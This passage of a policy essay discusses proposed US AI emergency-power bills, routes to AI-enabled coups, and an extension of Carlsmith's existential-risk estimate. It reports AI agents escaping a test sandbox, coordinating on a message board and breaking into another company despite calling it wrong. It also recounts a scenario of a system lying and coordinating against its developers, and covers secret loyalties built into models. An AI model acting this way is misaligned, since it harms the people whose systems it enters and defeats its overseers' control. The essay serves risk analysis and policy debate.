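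The bill might not have applied to the break-in that its sponsors cite, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. The exemption arguably ended when the agents left the sandbox, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. It would be better to settle this question before an emergency.

The bill would not have authorised the June order either, since a jailbreak reported by researchers is not one of its triggers. In *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (2026), Lieu criticises that order as an improvised use of a blunt trade law and objects that the government had no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. He is right about the problem, but his bill leaves the export powers untouched, so an administration that wanted to avoid the new procedure could still use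 them to issue a similar order.

### Other bills before Congress

By early December members of Congress had made much broader proposals. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bills differ most in what would allow the government to step in.

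| Proposal | Who decides | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of homeland security | An incident that has already happened |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The planned release of any advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act draft | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | A dangerous model, or capabilities that grow too fast |
| Superintelligence ban | Congress, which would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence | Superintelligence or listed "precursor" traits |

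Courts can ordinarily review a federal regulator's decisions, even if a bill provides no special appeal. How much power officials have may therefore depend more on what triggers their authority than on the appeal. Requiring approval before every release could stop a dangerous model before it hurt anyone, but it would also let officials block safe models. A ban gives officials less room to favour one company over another if its list of precursor traits is precise.

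Requiring approval before release would not have prevented the July break-in, because OpenAI never meant to release the research model. The SAFE AI draft would address that problem better by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might have heard about the agents' message board in May. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff also supports putting independent monitors inside the companies.

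None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass his bill that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### How control over AI could become control over a country

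*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, identifies three ways in which advanced AI could help a small group to seize power. AI systems that replace soldiers and officials could be loyal to one leader. A few insiders could build secret loyalties into a model that appears to serve everyone. A small group could also have exclusive access to AI with abilities such as weapons design, hacking or political strategy, so that nobody else could keep up.

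The argument depends on how many people a plot needs. If it needs 20 officials and each has a 90 per cent chance of going along, all 20 will do so only about 12 per cent of the time. If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs three people, the chance rises to 73 per cent. Needing many participants gives less protection than these figures suggest, because officials do not decide independently and many will join whichever side they expect to win. It still gives some protection, as the soldiers who hesitated in Seoul in 2024 showed.

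A head of government would have the easiest route to AI that is openly loyal to him, because armies already take orders from the top. After a frightening incident, he could argue that military AI must answer directly to him and that no company should be able to switch it off. The administration already decides informally who gets new models, and that power could also give him exclusive access to them.

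Secret loyalties would be easier for a developer's leaders to arrange, because they have the newest model before anyone else and few outsiders see how they train it. If each generation of AI helps to train the next, a secret loyalty could pass from one to another and eventually into systems that the government buys. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend inspections for secret loyalties and rules against AI systems helping with a coup, whoever asks.

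A joint project of government and industry could combine both dangers. Such a project could improve safety after an incident, because a single developer would have no domestic rival to race against and could slow down. But it would also remove the check that competing companies place on one another, and give the same few people control of the most capable models, the computing power and the authority to use force.

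*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, includes a merger of this kind. In one of its two endings, people keep control. Researchers at a fictional company, OpenBrain, find signs that their best system is working against them. A committee of company leaders and government officials cuts off the shared memory that the system's copies use to coordinate. Researchers then catch the system lying, and the company shuts it down. The president uses emergency economic powers to transfer its rivals' computing power to OpenBrain, which builds a safer superintelligence that obeys the committee.

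The people in the scenario contain the misaligned system's power-seeking and handle the episode well, but their response still leaves a small committee in charge of the most powerful technology in the world. The committee mostly uses its power for good, but nothing outside it could have forced it to. If its members had wanted to rule permanently, the successful response to the misaligned system would have given them the means.

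The scenario does not show that a coup is likely, and the United States in 2026 was far from one. Several companies had comparable models, no army depended on AI soldiers, and Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court. In June, the administration also backed down within three weeks. A coup of the kind Davidson and colleagues describe would need much more capable AI, and its leaders would have to trust that AI to obey. The present, more modest danger is that officials may acquire powers, and companies may get used to obeying them, before that technology exists.

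### The case for strong powers

Weak government powers would leave AI under the control of a few executives whom the public did not elect. In May, June and early July, OpenAI decided by itself to continue its tests despite repeated signs of trouble, which resulted in a break-in at another company. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, concludes from that summer's incidents that voluntary reporting is not enough. He wants compulsory reporting, government investigations and well-defined powers to respond before the next major incident.

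Lieu compares a shutdown order to a recall of contaminated food or a defective car, and cites polling in which 86 per cent of voters wanted AI companies to be able to switch off their models. The comparison is fair for the power to stop one product, but less so for the power to choose who may use it, which recall agencies do not have.

Some developers accept the need for such powers. Days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found it unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic repeated that position in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), while objecting to the order.

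Refusing to create government powers in advance may also lead to worse ones later. On 26 May, 17 days before the Commerce Department sent its letter, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that without an orderly process, a White House under pressure would improvise and probably overreach.

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) rated 13 government capabilities against a range of invented scenarios to work out what governments would need in a crisis. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 had no substitute, so lacking any one of them could defeat the whole response. The capabilities needed only in the most extreme scenarios were all forms of containment, applied to computing power, models, their deployment and infrastructure. These ratings are preliminary, since the team assigned them itself and rated each capability at most twice.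 They still point to a difficulty, because someone planning a coup would also want control over computing power and infrastructure.

### Safeguards against abuse

Governments can have strong powers over AI without giving officials the discretion they had in June. The table compares the June order with the Kill Switch Act.

| Safeguard | June export order | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Written trigger | No published standard | Yes, but one trigger is very broad |
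| Milder steps before a shutdown | A request to fix the flaw, by Sacks's account | Yes, and the order must be proportionate |
| Independent technical evidence | None published | Not required |
| Court review | Largely excluded by law | Only after the order takes effect |
| Automatic end date | None announced | None |

Other proposals would fill some of the gaps. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced on the same day as Lieu's bill, would require independent audits and reports of serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* mentions another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents. The article also suggests that officials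 could reduce secrecy by publishing a simple threshold, for example of computing power, while keeping their hacking tests classified. Developers would then know whether the rules applied to them.

Conner wants any restriction on a model to be temporary, public, and open to challenge in court, and he would consider letting Congress override it. An end date would be especially useful after an AI incident. If an order lapsed after two weeks unless a court or Congress renewed it, officials would have to present evidence of continuing danger instead of waiting for proof that engineers had deleted the last copy of the model.

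Separating the power to stop a model from the power to use it would also help. An official who can only switch models off cannot easily use them to run a country. He could still shut down every model except a favoured company's, so the same test should apply to all developers, including those that work for the government. The June order failed on this point, since Anthropic's rivals kept selling models that, by Anthropic's account, had the same capabilities. The executive order combines the two powers, because the agencies that decide which models are dangerous also get to use them first.

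## Adding indirect catastrophe to Carlsmith's estimate

War, infrastructure collapse and permanent emergency rule could each turn a contained AI episode into a catastrophe, but Carlsmith's 2021 estimate, the best-known numerical estimate of existential risk from AI, has no term for any of them. Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a probability, assuming the earlier premises were true. The right-hand column, calculated from his figures, shows how likely each premise is to be the first to fail.

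| Premise | Probability | First to fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Powerful planning systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 35% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 13% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that only look safe | 40% | 31.2% |
| 4. Deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.3% |
| 5. They permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% | 8.1% |
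| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 0.3% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 5.1 per cent, which Carlsmith rounds to 5. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't strictly fit the premises. He warns that the result is unstable. His low and high values for the premises give estimates from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his own central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood.

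In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10 per cent, without saying in his note which premises had changed. Both totals are now history, since they are years older than the break-in at Hugging Face and the models behind it. Anyone updating them today would have to decide which premises to raise, and the choice has a large effect on how often people regain control after serious damage:

| Change to the 2021 figures | Takeover | Premises 1 to 4 hold, 5 fails |
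|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1% | 8.1% |
| Premise 1 becomes certain | 7.9% | 12.5% |
| Premise 3 rises from 40% to 80% | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Premise 5 rises from 40% to 80% | 10.3% | 2.7% |

The last two rows have the same takeover risk, but in one of them people are six times as likely to suffer great damage and then regain control.

### The omitted branch

In the original figures, the probability that premises 1 to 4 all hold is 13.5 per cent. Premise 5 then has a 60 per cent chance of failing, so the probability that the first four premises hold and the fifth fails is about 8.1 per cent (0.1352 × 0.6). Carlsmith's multiplication treats all of these cases as free of existential catastrophe.

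This 8.1 per cent is an upper limit on the probability of a contained episode of that size, because premise 5 can also fail in other ways. People might be unable or unwilling to take back everything the AI systems had seized, and end up sharing power with them. Carlsmith thinks this situation would be dire and doubts that it would be stable. The struggle might also still be undecided in 2070, when his estimate ends.

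Let *q* be the chance that the episodes in this branch cause an existential catastrophe by some route other than takeover. The amount to add to Carlsmith's estimate is then 0.0811 × *q*:

| *q* | Added risk (percentage points) | New total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 5.2% |
| 5% | 0.41 | 5.5% |
| 20% | 1.6 | 6.8% |

*q* would have to be 63 per cent for indirect catastrophe to add as much risk as takeover. All three additions are smaller than the changes in Carlsmith's estimate, so they add little to the total. They could still affect what governments should do, because a crisis hotline or a stock of spare transformers might prevent an indirect catastrophe but would do little against a takeover.

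### Benefits that Carlsmith has already counted

Carlsmith's figures already include the main benefit of contained episodes, which is that early failures warn people, so we can add the harms of these episodes without subtracting that benefit again. He gives premise 4 only 65 per cent partly because he expects a good number of warning shots before any trillion-dollar failure, and people may respond to them well. He also puts premise 5 at only 40 per cent partly because the world might finally act after damage on that scale.

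Suppose that, without any warnings, Carlsmith would have given premise 4 a probability of 80 per cent and premise 5 one of 50 per cent. His total would have been 7.9 per cent, so his actual estimate of 5.1 per cent would already include a reduction of 2.8 percentage points for warnings. Lowering it again because warning shots help would count the same benefit twice.

The harms are harder to place, because some of them also work through a later takeover:

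| Consequence of a contained episode | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| Better safety research and regulation | Premises 4 and 5, which become less likely |
| A faster race with fewer precautions | Premises 4 and 5, which become more likely |
| Disorder that helps another AI system take over | Premise 5 |
| War or infrastructure collapse | *q* |
| Permanent rule by a human government | *q* |

Carlsmith explicitly leaves out cases in which AI gives power to the wrong people, so his total certainly omits the last row. The race belongs in *q* only if it leads to something other than a takeover, such as a war over an AI project.

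Carlsmith's estimate also leaves out some benefits. If an AI incident led the United States and China to set up a reliable crisis channel, that channel might later prevent a war that had nothing to do with AI. Carlsmith's premises don't cover that war, so the estimate omits this benefit. A full account would subtract such benefits from the added risk.

### Global catastrophe and recovery

Most routes in *q* require the episode to lead to a global catastrophe, with probability *g*, and the survivors to then fail to recover, with probability *r*. For these routes, *q* = *g* × *r*.

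Forecasts about nuclear war give a rough idea of *r*. In a survey of experts published in 2008 by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, respondents gave a 10 per cent chance that nuclear wars would kill a billion people by 2100, and a 1 per cent chance that they would cause human extinction. This implies extinction in about one in ten of the cases where nuclear wars kill a billion people.

A later exercise suggests a much lower figure. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 participants estimated long-term threats and tried to persuade one another. They included specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with a good forecasting record. The median superforecaster gave a 4 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year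 period before 2100. The superforecasters' median for extinction from nuclear weapons was 0.074 per cent, about 54 times lower.

For AI, the superforecasters' medians were 2.13 per cent for a catastrophe and 0.38 per cent for extinction (which the tournament defined to include cases with fewer than 5,000 survivors). They therefore thought an AI catastrophe was much more likely than a nuclear one to cause extinction. One argument in the tournament was that an AI system might deliberately remove people who threatened it. After a contained episode, no AI system would be hunting survivors, so the nuclear figures are a better guide to *r*.

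These ratios cover only extinction, whereas *r* also includes cases where survivors never rebuild. Ord argues in *The Precipice* that survivors probably would rebuild. Civilisation has arisen independently at least seven times, and survivors would still have domesticated crops and animals. They could also salvage iron from ruined cities, which is easier than smelting it from ore. But industrialisation began only once, and people have already burned much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach. A society could therefore recover its farms and towns without ever recovering modern industry, though it would have unlimited time to try.

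The table shows *q* for several values of *g* and *r*.

| | *r* = 2% | *r* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| ***g* = 2%** | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| ***g* = 10%** | 0.2% | 1% |
| ***g* = 50%** | 1% | 5% |

Reaching even 5 per cent would require half of these episodes to cause a global catastrophe and *r* to be at the high end. Carlsmith's comparisons make that look unlikely. He cites estimates that Chernobyl cost about $770 billion and that Covid cost the United States alone about $16 trillion, and neither came close to killing a tenth of humanity. An AI episode would be more dangerous than either if it looked like an attack, but *q* from war and collapse is probably below 1 per cent.

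A permanent dictatorship needs a separate term because it could begin without mass death. It would also be harder to recover from in one respect, since the regime would work to prevent recovery. Caplan guesses a 0.1 per cent chance of a lasting totalitarian world government if the number of countries does not fall, which would add very little. He guesses 25 per cent for a world with only one country, which would matter much more, but an episode would first have to help unite the world under one government. A *q* of 5 per cent or more would therefore have to come mainly from AI making dictatorships permanent, and there is no historical evidence for or against that.

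### Smaller triggers

The trillion-dollar threshold is a sensible way to identify AI systems that might take over the world, but it can miss episodes that might start a war. The assassination in Sarajevo itself did almost no economic damage. The break-in at Hugging Face falls outside premise 4 because it did too little damage and because OpenAI had not deployed the model.

Carlsmith's threshold applies to the total damage from all AI systems, so a thousand failures costing a billion dollars each would meet it, but one small failure at a bad moment would not. Small failures like this can happen even if premise 1, 2 or 3 is false, for example because nobody ever builds a system good enough at strategy to threaten humanity as a whole.

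On Carlsmith's estimates, there is an 86.5 per cent chance that at least one of premises 1 to 4 is false, which makes this more than ten times as likely as the omitted branch. If smaller episodes lead to existential catastrophe in only 0.5 per cent of these cases, they add 0.43 percentage points to the risk, slightly more than the omitted branch adds when *q* is 5 per cent.

One might arrive at such a number from the invented example for the escalation model, which gave 0.002 great-power wars a year, or about an 8 per cent chance of at least one between now and 2070. If every such war caused a global catastrophe and survivors failed to recover one time in 20, the chance of an existential catastrophe would be about 0.4 per cent. Those assumptions are pessimistic, because many great-power wars would stay conventional. Still, the example shows that small episodes could matter more than large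 ones because they are much more common.

### Counting the same war twice

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a military network, the government blames a rival, and the war that follows turns nuclear. An estimate of the risk of nuclear war from any cause and an estimate of the risk of disasters that AI sets off would both include this war, so adding them would count it twice. But if the first estimate were based only on past nuclear alarms and the second covered only AI takeovers, neither would include it.

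Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war over the coming century at about 1 in 1,000. If that figure includes wars triggered by AI, nuclear war can contribute at most about 1.2 per cent to *q*, because 0.0811 × 0.012 is about 1 in 1,000. It would contribute that much only if AI triggered every nuclear war that ended in existential catastrophe. If Ord's figure leaves out wars triggered by AI, it doesn't limit nuclear war's contribution to *q*.

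Ord's way of measuring risk factors avoids part of this problem, because nobody has to decide whether to attribute a war to AI or to nuclear weapons. But the contributions of different factors can overlap. Suppose 1 percentage point of risk comes from wars that would happen only if there were both an AI episode and a hostile rivalry. Removing either factor would eliminate that risk, so each contributes 1 point. Adding the contributions gives 2 points, twice the actual risk from these wars.

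The forecasting tournament's nuclear question counted deaths that would have been extremely unlikely "but for" the substantial involvement of nuclear weapons in the preceding year. Deaths from a nuclear war that began with an AI episode would clearly count. Under the same test for AI, they would also count as AI deaths if the two countries would otherwise almost certainly have stayed at peace. They would not count if the countries had been close to war anyway, or if the AI episode had happened two years earlier.

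Some participants also mentioned nuclear war when they explained their forecasts for AI. One argued that armed forces might adopt AI for strategic planning without understanding it, making nuclear war more likely. Adding the superforecasters' 4 per cent for nuclear weapons to their 2.13 per cent for AI would therefore probably count some wars twice.

The tournament's questions about catastrophe and extinction can also miss serious outcomes. They measured deaths, so a permanent dictatorship that killed few people would not count. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, a proposal for new forecasting tournaments, imagines a great-power war in the 2030s that involves biological, nuclear and automated weapons and kills at least 600 million people. A war with that death toll would be ten times as deadly as the Second World War, but it would kill about 7 per cent of humanity, which is below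 the tournament's threshold of 10 per cent.

The forecasts cannot settle how large the direct risk is either. Experts gave AI a 3 per cent chance of causing extinction by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' figure. Karger and colleagues report that neither group persuaded the other much in four months of discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, so their records don't yet show which one to trust. The tournament is also not an independent check on Carlsmith, because its organisers gave participants his estimate to read.

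### Damage that builds up over time

Using a single value of *q* means assuming that every episode strikes an equally healthy society. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives reasons to doubt this. It describes a "decisive" risk, in which an abrupt event such as a superintelligent AI's takeover ruins humanity's future. It also describes an "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse.

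Her example is set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made it hard to agree on facts, hackers routinely exploit household devices, and surveillance and unemployment have destroyed trust in governments. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Financial markets crash, and people who no longer believe official information riot instead of cooperating with repairs. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A society without the earlier problems might have survived the same cyberattack.

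On this view, people may partly recover after each shock and still be worse prepared for the next. In an invented example, the first of ten episodes has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. If that chance stays the same for each episode, the combined chance is about 1 per cent. If each episode leaves society so fragile that the next is 50 per cent more dangerous, the combined chance rises to about 11 per cent. If people learn enough from each episode to halve the danger of the next, it is 0.2 per cent.

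In 2026, OpenAI became much faster at noticing when its agents broke the rules, which should make the next episode less dangerous. But the June dispute over Anthropic's models left the American government with informal powers that it could misuse in a later crisis.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity or making recovery impossible. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites how quickly Covid disrupted economies everywhere. Covid is good evidence that a shock can spread, but weaker evidence that people can't recover from one. Connections also help with recovery. Power from France and Morocco helped Spain restart its grid, and Maersk rebuilt its network with data from Ghana.

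She does not estimate how likely an accumulative catastrophe is, and says researchers should test the idea with simulations. Her argument therefore shows how *q* could be much higher than a study of isolated episodes would suggest, but not that it is. Much of the damage in her example, such as unemployment and propaganda, involves no power-seeking. Only the damage caused by contained episodes belongs in *q*, even if the rest is just as dangerous.

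Her scenario also makes it harder to assign causes. Investigators would probably blame the cyberattack, because without it the collapse would not have happened when it did. A rule that counted only causes from the previous year would exclude the decades of damage that made the cyberattack fatal.

### If AI systems seek only limited power

Some philosophers think that takeover is much less likely than Carlsmith does. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with so many different goals that many kinds of AI system will pursue it. He thinks its defenders run together three claims:

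- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
- Many are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Few people seriously harm others in pursuit of great power, and fewer still want to rule the world. The argument for AI takeover needs the claim that AI systems would seek power on that last scale, and Thorstad argues that its defenders have mostly supported weaker claims.

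A common argument is that developers may train an AI system to pursue a goal that differs from what they want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a system that gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to test cancer treatments. Thorstad replies that language models already understand why that would be wrong. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone if it were a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

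That test measures a model's stated views, which may differ from its behavior. In July 2026, many of OpenAI's agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was wrong and then joined the attack, so moral understanding evidently did not stop them from taking unauthorized access.

Thorstad's reply to a mathematical argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) is stronger. In Turner and colleagues' model, an agent moves between states and gets rewards that depend on which states it visits. From some states it can reach many others, but once it shuts down it stays in one state forever. Turner and colleagues consider all the ways of swapping the rewards among the states. Shutting down is the best choice under relatively few of these arrangements, so they conclude that, for most goals, an agent would tend to avoid shutting down.

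Thorstad changes the model by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. Dreamland offers the most options, so the same theorem implies that an agent would tend to go there under most goals. If real AI systems would behave this way, developers could make them safe by offering them a Dreamland. Otherwise, counting options is a poor way to predict what real systems will do.

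Thorstad also doubts that agents with swapped rewards could easily have existed. He would much rather help an old woman across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on these two acts produces someone who would rather rob her, but that does not mean he came close to being that person. Similarly, an AI system's training makes some goals much more likely than others, so its developers would not be picking at random from all possible goals.

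Even if all of this is right, it doesn't rule out limited power-seeking. The July incident fits Thorstad's distinction well because the agents pursued power for a narrow purpose and there is no evidence that they aimed to disempower humanity.

Thorstad does not estimate *q*, and his argument gives no reason to change it. But it does affect how much *q* matters. Let *p*₅ and *p*₆ be the probabilities of premises 5 and 6. The ratio of the risk from the omitted branch to the risk of takeover is

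*q*(1 − *p*₅) / (*p*₅ × *p*₆)

The first four premises cancel out of the ratio of indirect catastrophe to takeover, which is about 1.6 × *q* with Carlsmith's figures. If someone accepted Thorstad's arguments and lowered *p*₅ from 40 to 5 per cent, the ratio would be 20 × *q*, so a *q* of 5 per cent would make indirect catastrophe as likely as takeover. They would probably lower the probabilities of premises 3 and 4 too, which would reduce both risks but not change the ratio. People who doubt that AI will take over therefore have more reason to consider indirect catastrophe when they think about existential risk from AI.

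### Do long chains of premises mislead?

Another objection is that multiplying many probabilities tends to give too low an answer. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple stage fallacy. People are often reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the combined probability too much. Six premises at 90 per cent each give a combined probability of 53 per cent, but six at 80 per cent give only 26 per cent.

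It is also hard to imagine already knowing that the earlier premises are true. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, people would know that aligning them was hard and that earlier precautions had failed. Both facts would make a takeover more likely. If Carlsmith did not fully allow for this and should have given premise 5 a probability of 60 per cent, the takeover risk would be 7.7 per cent and the omitted branch would shrink to 5.4 per cent.

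Carlsmith takes the objection seriously, but replies that a short argument can hide how many things have to happen. As a check, he condensed his argument into three premises with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which give 4.6 per cent. He also restated it in terms of humanity avoiding catastrophe, and put the probability of that at about 95 per cent. He admits the check is weak, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

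The longer version is clearly better for estimating indirect catastrophe because Carlsmith gave serious damage its own premise, without which the omitted branch would not be visible. The three-premise argument goes straight from building dangerous systems to disempowerment. If its last premise fails, which has a total probability of 18.2 per cent, the world could have suffered a trillion dollars of damage or no serious incident.

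The objection applies to *q* as well. A path with five steps, each with a probability of 30 per cent, has only a 0.24 per cent chance of happening if the steps are independent. But a government hostile enough to blame a rival is also more likely to retaliate and less likely to accept evidence that it was wrong. There are also several routes to catastrophe, so estimating only one of them will underestimate the total.

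One could instead estimate *q* directly from the record of very costly shocks. Suppose the past century had ten comparable shocks. None led to an existential catastrophe, but by the same calculation as for ten nuclear alarms, that record would rule out only values of *q* above about 26 per cent. All three values in the earlier table, including 20 per cent, would remain possible.
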